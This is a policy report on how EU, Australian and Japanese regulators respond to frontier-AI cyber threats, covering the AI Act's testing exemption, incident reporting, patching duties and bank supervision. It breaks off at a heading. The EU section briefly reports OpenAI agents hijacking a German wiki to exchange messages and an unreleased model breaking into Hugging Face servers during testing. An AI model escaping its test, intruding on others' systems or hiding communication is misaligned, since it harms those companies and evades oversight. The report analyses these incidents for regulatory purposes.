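On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any EU-based organisations.

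A separate case tested the duty to report incidents. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a German website that anyone could edit and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026)), but would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the date is crucial because Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what the company would do next.

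### Does the Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI's best defence may be that the Act does not apply to what happened. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission mentions this exemption in its published answers about the Act.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by Küsters for the European think tank CEP, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the duty to report incidents applies to developers of models on the market, and here the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters calls this gap structural, because companies carry out their most demanding tests before release. OpenAI says that an internal research model that it never released carried out most of the intrusion.

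Virkkunen disagrees about the Act's reach. In October she said the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models and that Europe was well equipped to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

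The law gives that view some support. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. It must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and the Commission says it must do this before the model goes on the EU market. These duties would make little sense if the law never covered what a developer does before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points to similar wording in the Code, which asks signatories to manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

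Pistillo, of the model-testing company Apollo Research, wrote before the incidents and focused mainly on models used only inside a company. He argues that the exemption ends when a developer starts using a model for its own work, even if customers never get it. On that reading, the exemption would still cover a model that was only being tested. But if OpenAI staff were already using the research model for everyday work when it broke out, OpenAI would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

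The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, even though the models ended up on real companies' servers.

These provisions can be reconciled if the duties begin when a developer markets a model but also cover how it prepared that model for release. The Commission could then examine how a company had tested any model it now sells, but it would have a much weaker case over a research model that never reached the market. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved in each incident. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, it would be easier to apply the Act to its role in the incident. The same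 would be true of any Claude model that Anthropic had already released.

The EU's courts could settle the question if the Commission fines a company and the company appeals, but that could take years. Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify now how developers should report serious incidents during testing, and contrasts the gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would also help developers, who currently have to guess whether an escape during a test triggers the five-day reporting deadline. But if the exemption does cover such tests, guidance cannot override it, and EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

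### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of software makers

Attackers can use models from developers the Commission does not supervise, and the vulnerabilities those models find are in other companies' software. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU, wherever the maker is based.

A maker has to design its product securely and may not put it on the market with a known vulnerability that attackers could exploit. It has to list the product's components, including open-source ones, so it can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. It must then fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

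The duties start on different dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the independent bodies that will check certain higher-risk products |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including secure design and security updates |

The reporting duty is therefore the part that already affects the response to frontier AI. A maker that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It submits these reports through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team.

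Makers do not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. Such a duty would not have covered, for example, the Firefox flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos and fixed before anyone attacked. Because reports arrive only after an attack has begun, the platform can do less to help defenders prepare. The platform is therefore also a somewhat less attractive target than America's Gold Eagle, which collects flaws that attackers may not know about.

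The secure-design rules do not start until 20 months after the Mythos Preview announcement, and they exclude products already on the market by then unless the maker substantially changes them. Much of the old software that worries bank supervisors will therefore be exempt, although the reporting duty does cover older products. Like DORA, the Act sets no deadline in days for producing a patch, so regulators will have to decide what "without delay" means when an attacker can write an exploit in hours.

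Volunteers who give away open-source code non-commercially have no duties under the Act. Foundations that support such projects have light duties and face no fines. Companies that build the code into commercial products must check it, which gives them a reason to help the volunteers but does not oblige them to pay. The Commission's action plan tries to fill this gap with a voluntary campaign. ENISA would match important open-source projects with sponsors, such as governments or companies, that can lend them skilled people or AI tools. A pilot is due in the last quarter of 2026.

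### NIS2 and the organisations that use the software

A patch only works once it is installed, and the NIS2 Directive covers many of the organisations that need to install them. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, public administration and banking, though DORA's more specific rules take precedence for banking. NIS2 also covers cloud companies, whose online services are largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

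These organisations must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and have a process for handling vulnerabilities. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. After a significant incident, the organisation has 24 hours to warn the authorities, 72 hours to give a fuller account and normally a month to deliver a final report. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

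NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to turn it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in July 2026 the Commission was still asking governments to finish "as a matter of urgency". Until they do, a hospital or water company may face weaker supervision in one country than a similar organisation does in another. The Commission also asked national authorities to consider advanced AI in their supervision. It asked the organisations they supervise to prepare for more frequent attacks and install patches faster, but the action plan creates no new legal duty to do so.

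### Europe's own evaluators

The Commission can demand access to a model, but it also needs people who can test it. It has hired outside specialists, including the American evaluator METR, to help regulators recognise models that might evade human control (The Irish Times (2026)). According to the action plan, most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

The Commission therefore plans to fund an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity. It expects the capacity to be operational in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Evaluators would measure what a model can do and check whether the developer's safeguards work. Developers could use the capacity for the outside evaluations called for in the Code, and the AI Office could use the results in its supervision. The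 evaluators will not certify models or decide whether a company has broken the law.

This should make the AI Office less dependent on developers' own tests, but the evaluators will need early access to models and enough computing power to test them thoroughly. They will also have to compete with AI companies for staff. An evaluation that takes months could be out of date by the time it is published, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven months after Mythos Preview.

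ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also developing a secure testing platform, due in the last quarter of 2026, to find out how well AI can defend systems. For example, a power company could let an AI model search for vulnerabilities in a simulated copy of its network before trying the model on the real one. ENISA would collect the results and share general lessons. The platform will not check whether models comply with the AI Act.

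Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, but the platform will not supply models to participating organisations, which must arrange their own access and pay their own costs. A hospital or utility that cannot get Mythos therefore won't be able to test it on the platform.

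## How has Australia responded?

Australian regulators responded to Claude Mythos by telling financial firms to meet their existing security duties faster and more thoroughly. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) wrote to every bank, insurer and pension fund it oversees on 30 April 2026. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and the conduct of financial firms, followed with a letter on 8 May. Neither regulator wrote new rules, but they met more than 380 organisations in June and July to compare preparations and published a list of questions for boards in August.

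### The standards APRA already had

CPS 234, APRA's legally binding prudential standard on information security, has applied since 2019 to all banks, insurers and trustees of superannuation funds, the retirement funds into which Australian employers pay. A firm must keep its security in proportion to the threats it faces, test its defences regularly and check that suppliers who hold its data protect that data. Its board is ultimately responsible for its information security. Because the required level of security rises with the threat, APRA could ask for stronger security after Mythos without amending the standard.

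CPS 230, which has applied since July 2025, covers operational risk, the danger of losses from failed systems, processes or people. A firm has to identify its critical operations, such as payments, decide how much disruption to each one it can tolerate, and plan how to stay within those limits. The standard also covers "material service providers", the suppliers a firm relies on for this work. A bank that used an AI model to run a critical operation would therefore need a plan for the model becoming unavailable.

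Small banks get no exemption from CPS 234. Therese McCarthy Hockey, one of the members who run APRA, accepted in *Therese McCarthy Hockey’s opening remarks to Finsia’s Regulators* that lower security expectations could cut small banks' costs and help them compete with larger rivals. She still opposed lower expectations because AI and geopolitical tension were making the threat worse.

In an April letter to firms, APRA (2026) called its framework "technology and vendor agnostic", meaning that the same duties apply whatever tool a firm or an attacker uses. APRA said in the accompanying press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", so it could still introduce an AI standard later.

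A general push for lighter regulation may also have made a new standard less attractive, although APRA did not give this as a reason. In May, Australia's financial regulators published a plan to reform their rules and collect less duplicate data. In its August corporate plan, APRA promised to keep the total burden on firms broadly flat, according to *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026). APRA also wrote in its System Risk Outlook (2026) that it does not pursue "safety at all costs", because a regime that allowed no failures would stop firms from taking useful risks.

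### What APRA found inside large firms

The April letter reports findings from a review that APRA had planned before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos. In September 2025, *Finding balance at a time of rising risk* (Gower, 2025) announced that APRA would examine how some larger institutions were using AI. APRA staff reviewed 11 banks, insurers and superannuation trustees late that year. The review therefore mostly covered how firms manage their own AI and did not test whether they could withstand an attack by a model like Mythos.

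APRA found that boards were keen on AI's benefits, but many directors were still acquiring the technical knowledge they needed to question managers about its risks. Boards relied too heavily on AI suppliers' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at problems such as unpredictable behaviour or the effect on critical operations. Suppliers have an interest in presenting their products well, so a board that hears mainly from them is badly placed to meet its responsibilities under CPS 234.

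Security teams were patching too slowly for the new threat. Some firms were already using AI to find vulnerabilities but struggled to fix them as quickly. AI-written software was also arriving faster than their change-approval procedures could comfortably handle. APRA did not publish how many days the firms took to install patches, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind they were or measure later improvement.

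Several other findings would matter in an attack:

- Systems for controlling who can access what had not yet adapted to AI agents, which can hold passwords and permissions as employees do.
- Some staff used AI tools that their firm had not approved. Many firms relied on written policies or checks afterwards instead of technically blocking the tools.
- Some firms depended on one AI provider for several purposes, and few had tested how they would replace it.
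- Contracts often lacked clear rights to audit the provider, or duties on the provider to report incidents and changes to its model.

Most of the firms knew that the existing standards covered AI, but few had working procedures for applying them. This finding supports APRA's view that the law already applied, but also shows that a general legal duty had not been enough to change many firms' practices.

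### What APRA expects, and what it threatens

APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to challenge managers, and to decide in advance what would make them intervene if a system went wrong. It listed security measures: prompt patching, strict control of powerful user accounts, automated searches for vulnerabilities, penetration testing and limits on what AI agents can do. Firms should also test AI-generated code thoroughly and trace their AI suppliers' suppliers. Where AI supports a critical operation, they need a credible way to continue without it.

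The letter is a supervisory expectation, like much of what European authorities issued. But APRA did not ask firms to submit a plan, although the ECB later did, and it set no deadline for meeting the expectations. It encouraged firms to contact their supervisors early if they had serious concerns.

APRA promised to take "stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement" if a firm fails to manage AI risks adequately for its size and complexity. A formal case would presumably need to show a breach of a standard such as CPS 234. The threat of enforcement is therefore credible for a bank that leaves serious vulnerabilities unpatched, but less so for one whose directors merely know too little about AI.

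### ASIC's letter to licence holders

ASIC Commissioner Simone Constant wrote on 8 May to all holders of an Australian financial services licence and to firms that trade on Australia's markets. Many recipients, such as brokers and financial advisers, are not supervised by APRA. ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) told them not to "wait for perfect clarity" before acting, and set out twelve steps. Constant acknowledged that "these are not new expectations", and most of the steps were familiar, such as removing unnecessary access rights and rehearsing the response to an attack.

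Two of the steps respond more directly to what Mythos had changed. Constant asked firms to consider the combined effect of related vulnerabilities, because an attacker can now more easily combine several small weaknesses to break in. She also asked them to consider the difficulties of daily patching. A firm used to monthly updates would have to decide who tests and approves each patch and what happens if one breaks something, then follow that process every day.

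Constant wanted boards to base their confidence on test results, audit findings and lessons from past incidents, not just on managers' assurances. APRA's complaint about supplier presentations was similar, but ASIC's point applied to cyber security as a whole.

ASIC was inconsistent about whether firms had to table the letter. Constant ended it with "Please ensure this letter is tabled and discussed" at the firm's board and risk committees, but in a press release the same day, ASIC said firms "are required to" table it. ASIC named no legal basis or penalty in either document, so the letter's wording is the better guide to what it asked.

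ASIC's stronger argument came from a recent court case against FIIG Securities, an investment firm that had to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures. Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) point out in *The clock is at a minute to midnight* that ASIC won the case under the general obligations of a financial services licence. The court held that a firm's management of cyber risk must be demonstrably effective and proportionate to the firm's size, nature and complexity. ASIC can therefore take a firm to court over poor security without any rule that mentions AI.

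### McCarthy Hockey's speech of 24 June

On 12 June, a US directive led Anthropic to cut off foreign users, including Australian organisations that had only just gained access to its newest models. On 24 June, McCarthy Hockey gave APRA's fullest explanation of its thinking at a finance industry conference in Melbourne. She told firms to treat a decision like the US one as a "sovereign access risk" and to plan for losing any foreign model they relied on.

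She argued that AI had changed which vulnerabilities firms should fix first. Security teams cannot fix everything, so they rank flaws by severity and leave minor ones for later. But Mythos can chain minor flaws into a serious breach, so some may need fixing much sooner, which adds work for teams that were already behind.

She proposed that firms use AI for defence as well. In the published text of the speech, APRA highlighted her claim that "nothing will achieve this faster than AI", referring to finding and patching vulnerabilities. She said firms could use frontier models or the advanced models already widely available. But she warned them not to "mistake access to frontier AI models for resilience", and to start with basic security while they waited.

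#### What she asked of firms with early access

McCarthy Hockey expected Australia's largest organisations to get the strongest models first. Like the ESRB, she worried that weaker firms could endanger the rest, because an attacker can enter a large bank through a smaller company linked to it. She cited a World Economic Forum paper reporting that 77% of organisations used AI for cyber security, but that smaller ones tended to lag.

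Her proposed remedy was a "Team Australia" approach. She said "we expect to see" organisations with early access "sharing information and insights with peers and suppliers". This could include vulnerabilities that AI had uncovered, the models' limitations, ways to get round their safeguards, and good defensive uses. She compared this to the way banks already share information about scams.

News reports described the request differently. Croft (2026), in *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights*, called it an instruction and attributed it to APRA's letter of 30 April, which contains no such request. Suljanovic (2026), in *‘Fight fire with fire’*, wrote that APRA was "encouraging" collaboration.

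"We expect" is stronger than encouragement when a supervisor says it, but McCarthy Hockey set no deadline, did not specify how firms should share and mentioned no consequence for refusing. CPS 234 and CPS 230 cover a firm's own security and suppliers, and do not require it to help a competitor. The request is therefore best read as an expectation that APRA would find hard to enforce. Later in the speech she praised big institutions for volunteering their expertise, which fits this reading.

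Sharing could help a great deal with common software. If a large bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a product that fifty small lenders also run, it can alert the maker, and the resulting patch protects everyone. Sharing helps much less with programs a small bank wrote for itself, because nobody else will have scanned them. Firms would also have to be careful about when they share, because telling hundreds of companies about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, a risk critics also saw in America's Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

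Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, responded positively. Its chief security officer, Nicola Nicol, told Croft that improving security required sharing "intelligence, knowledge and insights" with government and industry, including about frontier models. The bank has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably has more to share than most. Superannuation funds were also trying to coordinate their response to cyber attacks by the time of the April letter, according to Capital Brief's *APRA warns banks, super funds and insurers have fallen behind*.

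### The roundtables and the questions for boards

APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables in June and July for firms to share what they had learned. More than 600 people from over 380 organisations attended. The two authorities invited banks, insurers and funds, as well as mortgage brokers, payment companies and important technology suppliers that neither regulates. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, supported the meetings, and officials from the central bank, the Treasury and the competition regulator also took part.

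In August the regulators APRA and ASIC published a summary, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). Participants agreed that basic security mattered most, and that slow decisions could do as much damage as weak technology. If an attack unfolds in hours, a bank may not have time to gather its directors to debate shutting down a payment service, so the board has to settle beforehand who can make that decision.

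Participants were more cautious than McCarthy Hockey about using AI for defence. They saw promise in AI that finds vulnerabilities or reviews code, but said few firms could yet use it at scale with proper controls and a way to measure the results. This is compatible with the World Economic Forum's 77% figure, which counts any use of AI in cyber security, however limited. But the participants' views suggest that access to a powerful model would not quickly help most firms make repairs faster.

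The paper includes questions for boards, drawn from the discussions, together with the evidence that would show a firm was prepared:

| Subject | What the board should ask | Evidence of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a crisis | Have we already decided who can shut systems down, and have we practised under pressure? | Crisis exercises, clear authority, and signs that AI risk has affected spending or risk limits |
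| Basic security | Can we fix critical vulnerabilities fast enough, and recover from a quicker attack? | Tested backups, strong identity checks, and repairs within "acceptable timeframes" |
| Shared suppliers | Which suppliers support our critical operations, and what if one that many firms use fails? | Maps of dependencies and tested alternatives |
| Working with others | Are we helping with shared risks, and have we dealt with the legal obstacles? | Joint exercises and membership of information-sharing groups |

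APRA and ASIC advise boards to treat it as a priority gap if they would be debating a key decision for the first time during an attack. This is probably the most useful test in the paper, because a director with no technical training can apply it. The question about repairs is harder to answer because the regulators did not define an acceptable timeframe. Two boards could give the same confident answer even if one takes two days to apply an urgent patch and the other takes three weeks.

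Competition law is one of the legal obstacles, because banks that exchange commercially sensitive information or coordinate their dealings with a supplier could be accused of acting as a cartel. The regulators told firms with this concern to apply to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission for an exemption, but a formal application suits a standing arrangement better than an urgent warning about a new flaw.

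After the roundtables, some larger firms arranged practical workshops for other firms. ASIC quoted McCarthy Hockey, by then APRA's deputy chair, calling the larger firms' willingness to share "particularly encouraging". The workshops are the best public evidence that her June request had some effect. The regulators did not report how many firms attended or whether any fixed vulnerabilities as a result.

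### Technical advice from the Australian Signals Directorate

APRA and ASIC left the technical detail to ASD and referred firms to its guidance. ASD had published advice on frontier models and cyber security by the end of April, when APRA cited it, and it was one of the agencies behind the Five Eyes warning in June. By August its guidance covered several kinds of reader and problem:

- *Frontier AI Cyber Threat Considerations for Boards of Directors* is for people who oversee security but do not run it.
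- *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* is for government, critical infrastructure and large companies.
- *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* covers the defensive uses that interested roundtable participants.
- *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* and *When AI agents take unexpected actions* deal with risks from a firm's own AI agents.

ASD also maintains the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections that includes patching, multifactor authentication and regular backups. Its maturity model lets an organisation judge how thoroughly it has put them in place. The government offers small firms a free, anonymous online Cyber Health Check that lists things to improve.

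ASD's advice does not legally bind banks, but APRA told firms to take note of it, and CPS 234 requires security that keeps up with threats. A bank that ignored the advice would probably have to show APRA that it had achieved the same protection another way. Relying on ASD also lets the guidance change quickly, because APRA does not have to consult on a new standard each time a stronger model appears.

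### Suppliers outside the regulators' reach

The heads of the main financial agencies (APRA, ASIC, the Treasury and the Reserve Bank of Australia) meet as the Council of Financial Regulators. On 23 June the council called frontier AI "a step change in the threat landscape for the financial system", as quoted in Capital Brief's *Regulators and security agencies sound alarm on frontier AI threat*. It also discussed its members' work to make firms more resilient (Council of Financial Regulators, 2026).

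By September, Australian regulators were concentrating on the risk from outside companies on which finance depends, a problem that letters to banks could not solve. The Council of Financial Regulators called these companies "a key systemic vulnerability" and discussed ways to close gaps in their oversight. The Reserve Bank was working on this with the National Office of Cyber Security. Unlike EU authorities under DORA, Australian supervisors still mostly have to reach such suppliers through the firms that use them, although APRA also planned to speak to AI suppliers directly.

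The gap is harder to close because many of the suppliers are abroad. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reported in November that 80 of APRA's top 100 service providers were offshore. Even a new Australian law might have limited effect on a foreign company that serves many larger markets.

The Reserve Bank also warned on 1 October, in its half-yearly review of financial stability, that frontier AI was reducing the cost and expertise needed for sophisticated attacks on financial institutions and market infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026). Like the ESRB in Europe, the Reserve Bank thought the danger could grow before firms saw the full benefit of AI in their defences. The review set no requirements for banks.

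### The government's broader AI plans

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of national AI standards on 15 July and created an Office of AI to design them. *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (Sinha and Maguire, 2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in early 2027. The standards would be binding, but they mainly address subjects other than cyber risk. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page lists energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators.

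On 20 August, Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI, which may give cyber security more attention. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists cyber security among the areas of law identified for possible AI-specific reform. Australia recently set up an AI Safety Institute, which the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* mentions in connection with consumer safety. None of this yet gives an Australian authority powers like the European Commission's over AI developers.

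### Are the existing duties enough?

APRA's own evidence makes a good case for a firmer response. CPS 234 had been in force for more than six years when APRA reviewed the 11 firms, yet these large institutions, with more money and specialists than most, were still patching too slowly. Telling firms again to patch promptly, without saying how promptly, may not change much. APRA could have asked for dated plans, as the ECB did, without a new law.

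Progress since April also seems limited. Wood (2026), in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*, reported on 12 November that APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, had said that two of its three concerns about AI had escalated. Stronger models kept appearing whatever Australian banks did, so the worsening threat does not prove that the letters failed. Governance also remains weak, which is more awkward for APRA because it had asked boards to fix this in April.

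The regulators say that firms already have binding duties and that the problem is how well they carry them out. A bank that leaves a dangerous flaw open is already in breach of CPS 234, so an AI standard would add little. A detailed standard could also encourage firms to satisfy its wording without becoming safer. In a September report on AI governance in finance, the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney also warned against "tick-box" governance (Martin, 2026, *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance*). But they found, as APRA had, that governance was lagging.

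This argument is convincing against calls for a separate AI rulebook, but weaker against calls for deadlines and reporting. A supervisor can ask each bank how long it takes to install an urgent patch, then publish the industry average, without prescribing how banks do the work. The FIIG case shows that ASIC can enforce general duties, but a court can only judge failures that have already occurred. As of early December, no Australian regulator seems to have publicly penalised a firm for being unprepared for frontier AI.

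APRA has promised closer checks. Under a plan published in August, it will examine whether firms are becoming more resilient to AI-assisted attacks and how they manage their dependence on shared technology, according to GRC Report. It will also review how they apply CPS 230. In 2027, its stress test will for the first time model disruption caused by AI, according to Recamara. If APRA publishes the results, outsiders will be able to judge for the first time whether firms have improved since the 2025 review.

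## How has Japan responded?

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, developed its response with the companies it would affect, including developers of the AI models. It brought them into a working group on 14 May 2026. On 22 May, it asked financial firms to prepare for a large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities and to decide in advance when they would switch off their own online services to keep attackers out. Other parts of the government had given similar advice to power companies, hospitals and other infrastructure operators on 18 May.

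### The laws Japan already had

The Financial Services Agency's *Guidelines on Cybersecurity for the Financial Sector* (2024) cover almost every kind of financial firm, from the largest banks to money lenders and cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms should generally carry out the "fundamental" measures, such as keeping track of their systems and installing patches on time. The "recommended" measures are more advanced, and the agency offers them as examples for major banks and market operators to consider.

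The guidelines are based on the Banking Act and similar laws but are not themselves a statute. Those laws require sound and appropriate business operations, and the FSA treats cybersecurity as part of that requirement. Its inspectors check firms' security, taking into account their size and business. The FSA also reminds directors that they can face claims for damages if poor cybersecurity management harms their company or anyone else.

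Japan's parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence" on 16 May 2025, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. They let the government act against attackers before or during an attack, for instance by entering and disabling a computer that an attacker is using. They also require operators of core infrastructure to report attacks. The software developer Jxck (2026) notes in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* that the main law had only just come into force when the government drew up emergency measures in the autumn. The new powers may stop an attacker whom officials have identified, but they don't fix the software that let the attacker in.

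The AI Promotion Act, also from 2025, gives officials much less power. It commits the government to supporting AI research and use, and allows it to look into harmful cases and offer guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act has no fines. No Japanese authority could have used the Act to order Anthropic to delay Mythos Preview or hand it over for testing, so inviting the company to a meeting was a more realistic option.

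In December 2025 Yoichi Iida, Japan's National Cyber Director, said that the country still lagged behind the United States and Europe in cybersecurity and that its effort to catch up had "just started", according to The Star's *Japan’s cyber chief warns nation still behind on cybersecurity* (2025). A new national strategy that month relied heavily on cooperation. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* describes a council in which the government and infrastructure operators would exchange information.

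### From the April meeting to the working group

Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister and minister for financial services, called the first meeting on 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement. The attendance list in the FSA's newsletter, *アクセスFSA* (2026), includes Bank of Japan governor Kazuo Ueda and the heads of the three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho), who brought senior security executives. The chief executive of Japan Exchange Group, which runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office also came.

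Katayama told reporters afterwards that finance needed special attention because banks are unusually closely connected and process transactions in real time, so an attack on one could quickly move markets or damage confidence in others. "We must win the battle surrounding AI," she said, as quoted in Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*. She wanted banks to patch vulnerabilities sooner after learning of them.

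At the meeting she proposed a working group of specialists, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. The comparison is a little misleading, because Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a model to use. The Japanese group was for discussing the threat and agreeing on precautions, and membership did not in itself give a bank access to Mythos.

The government stepped up its response on 12 May, when Katayama held talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Devdiscourse's *Japan Launches Task Force to Tackle AI Cybersecurity Threats in Finance* (2026) reported that the new group would work with the US government. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to act as soon as possible on AI-assisted attacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*.

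The working group first met on 14 May, with Mizuho's chief information security officer in the chair. It had 36 members besides the FSA, which acted as secretariat. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026) lists them:

| Members | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banks and the exchange group | The three largest banks, two smaller ones (Seven Bank and Rakuten Bank) and Japan Exchange Group |
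| AI and cloud companies | Anthropic's Japanese unit, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft Japan, Amazon Web Services Japan |
| Companies that build and run computer systems | NTT Data, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, IBM Japan |
| Industry bodies | Associations for regional banks, credit cooperatives, insurers and securities dealers |
| Public bodies | Bank of Japan, Ministry of Finance, National Cybersecurity Office, Japan's AI Safety Institute |

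OpenAI appears in the list under its American parent company, not a Japanese unit. The FSA said it would not disclose the discussions because they involved information about cybersecurity.

### The request of 22 May

The group's conclusions became nine measures, which the Financial Services Agency (FSA) sent to financial firms on 22 May. An English version followed on 15 June. The FSA's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) is a request from the FSA alone. The Bank of Japan belonged to the group that compiled the measures, but the covering letter does not present it as a joint sender.

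The FSA expected AI to uncover many vulnerabilities in a short time, leading to a surge of patches. It also cited the British AISI's caution about well-defended systems and concluded that firms should keep working on basic security.

Firms had about one month as a general guideline, which would mean until late June. It is unclear whether the FSA wanted them to finish by then or only to have made real progress. Closing an unused network connection takes minutes, but replacing a system that its maker no longer supports, another of the measures, can take years.

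#### Deciding what to patch

The FSA accepted that firms could not hire many more IT staff at short notice, so it wanted them to prioritize. A bank should first identify its most important services and the systems behind them, starting with those that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking. It should then record which software each system runs, so that staff can tell at once which systems need a new patch. It should also install overdue patches and remove unneeded administrator accounts. If the team is still too small, the bank should move people from other IT projects.

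Security teams usually rank vulnerabilities by their severity score, from 0 to 10 in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and by whether an exploit already exists. The FSA warned that attackers increasingly use low-scoring vulnerabilities and that an exploit may appear immediately after a patch. A bank therefore has to consider how each vulnerability could affect its own services. This takes more skilled work than sorting a list by score, and the list is getting longer.

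The FSA also told firms to consider testing patches less, which is unusual advice for a bank supervisor to put in writing. It told top executives to recognise that system failures might become more frequent as a result, and left each firm to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving systems unpatched.

A bank that can't patch a system quickly can use a virtual patch, which is a filter placed in front of the system to block attempts to exploit the flaw. The flaw remains, and an attacker may get through by changing the exploit or finding a route around the filter. The FSA therefore wanted other barriers too, including divided networks and stronger login checks for administrators.

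#### Getting suppliers to turn up

Many Japanese financial firms pay outside companies to maintain their systems, so the Financial Services Agency told them to check that their maintenance contracts cover patching, including at night and on holidays, and state who is responsible for each step. It also told them to ask whether their suppliers have enough staff to help all their customers in the same week.

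That last question is especially relevant for small lenders. According to the FSA's 2024 guidelines, many credit cooperatives share core systems and internet banking run by a common centre. All of them therefore stay exposed to a flaw in those systems until the centre repairs it. The FSA asked firms to prepare for a shortage of suppliers' staff by agreeing in advance which repairs come first and who may accept the risk of waiting.

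A supplier has a limited number of engineers, whatever response times its contracts specify. If ten banks demand priority from the same supplier under similar contracts, some will have to wait, and the request does not include a rule for deciding which.

#### Switching off before an attack

Under the recovery measure, firms should assume that some attacks will succeed, check their emergency plans and consider suspending important services on their own initiative when the danger is high. They need internal criteria for a suspension and a plan for telling customers. The same applies to services that several firms share or rent from a cloud company.

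Suppose researchers announce a vulnerability in the software behind a bank's website, and an exploit appears that evening. If the supplier needs until morning to prepare a patch, the bank could take its website offline overnight. Customers would lose access for some hours, but the bank would avoid a break-in that might have taken weeks to recover from.

On 18 June, the chair of Japan's banking lobby warned the public that banks might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI became a serious threat to the banking system, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). The business journalist 髙岡 (2026), in *危険すぎるAI｢ミュトス｣登場で金融庁がシステム停止も認める方針転換！*, called the FSA's acceptance of shutdowns a change of policy. The FSA had previously been strict about outages, and in 2021 it formally ordered Mizuho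 to improve after a series of them. Bank executives would be unlikely to risk a voluntary shutdown if they expected the same treatment.

The FSA did not say how much danger justifies a shutdown, which lets each bank take its own systems into account. But if one bank closes its website while a similar bank keeps its site open, customers may conclude that the first has been hacked and move their money. A common alert from the FSA or the banking association, telling customers that several banks were closing their websites for repairs, would make this less likely.

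### How binding is the request?

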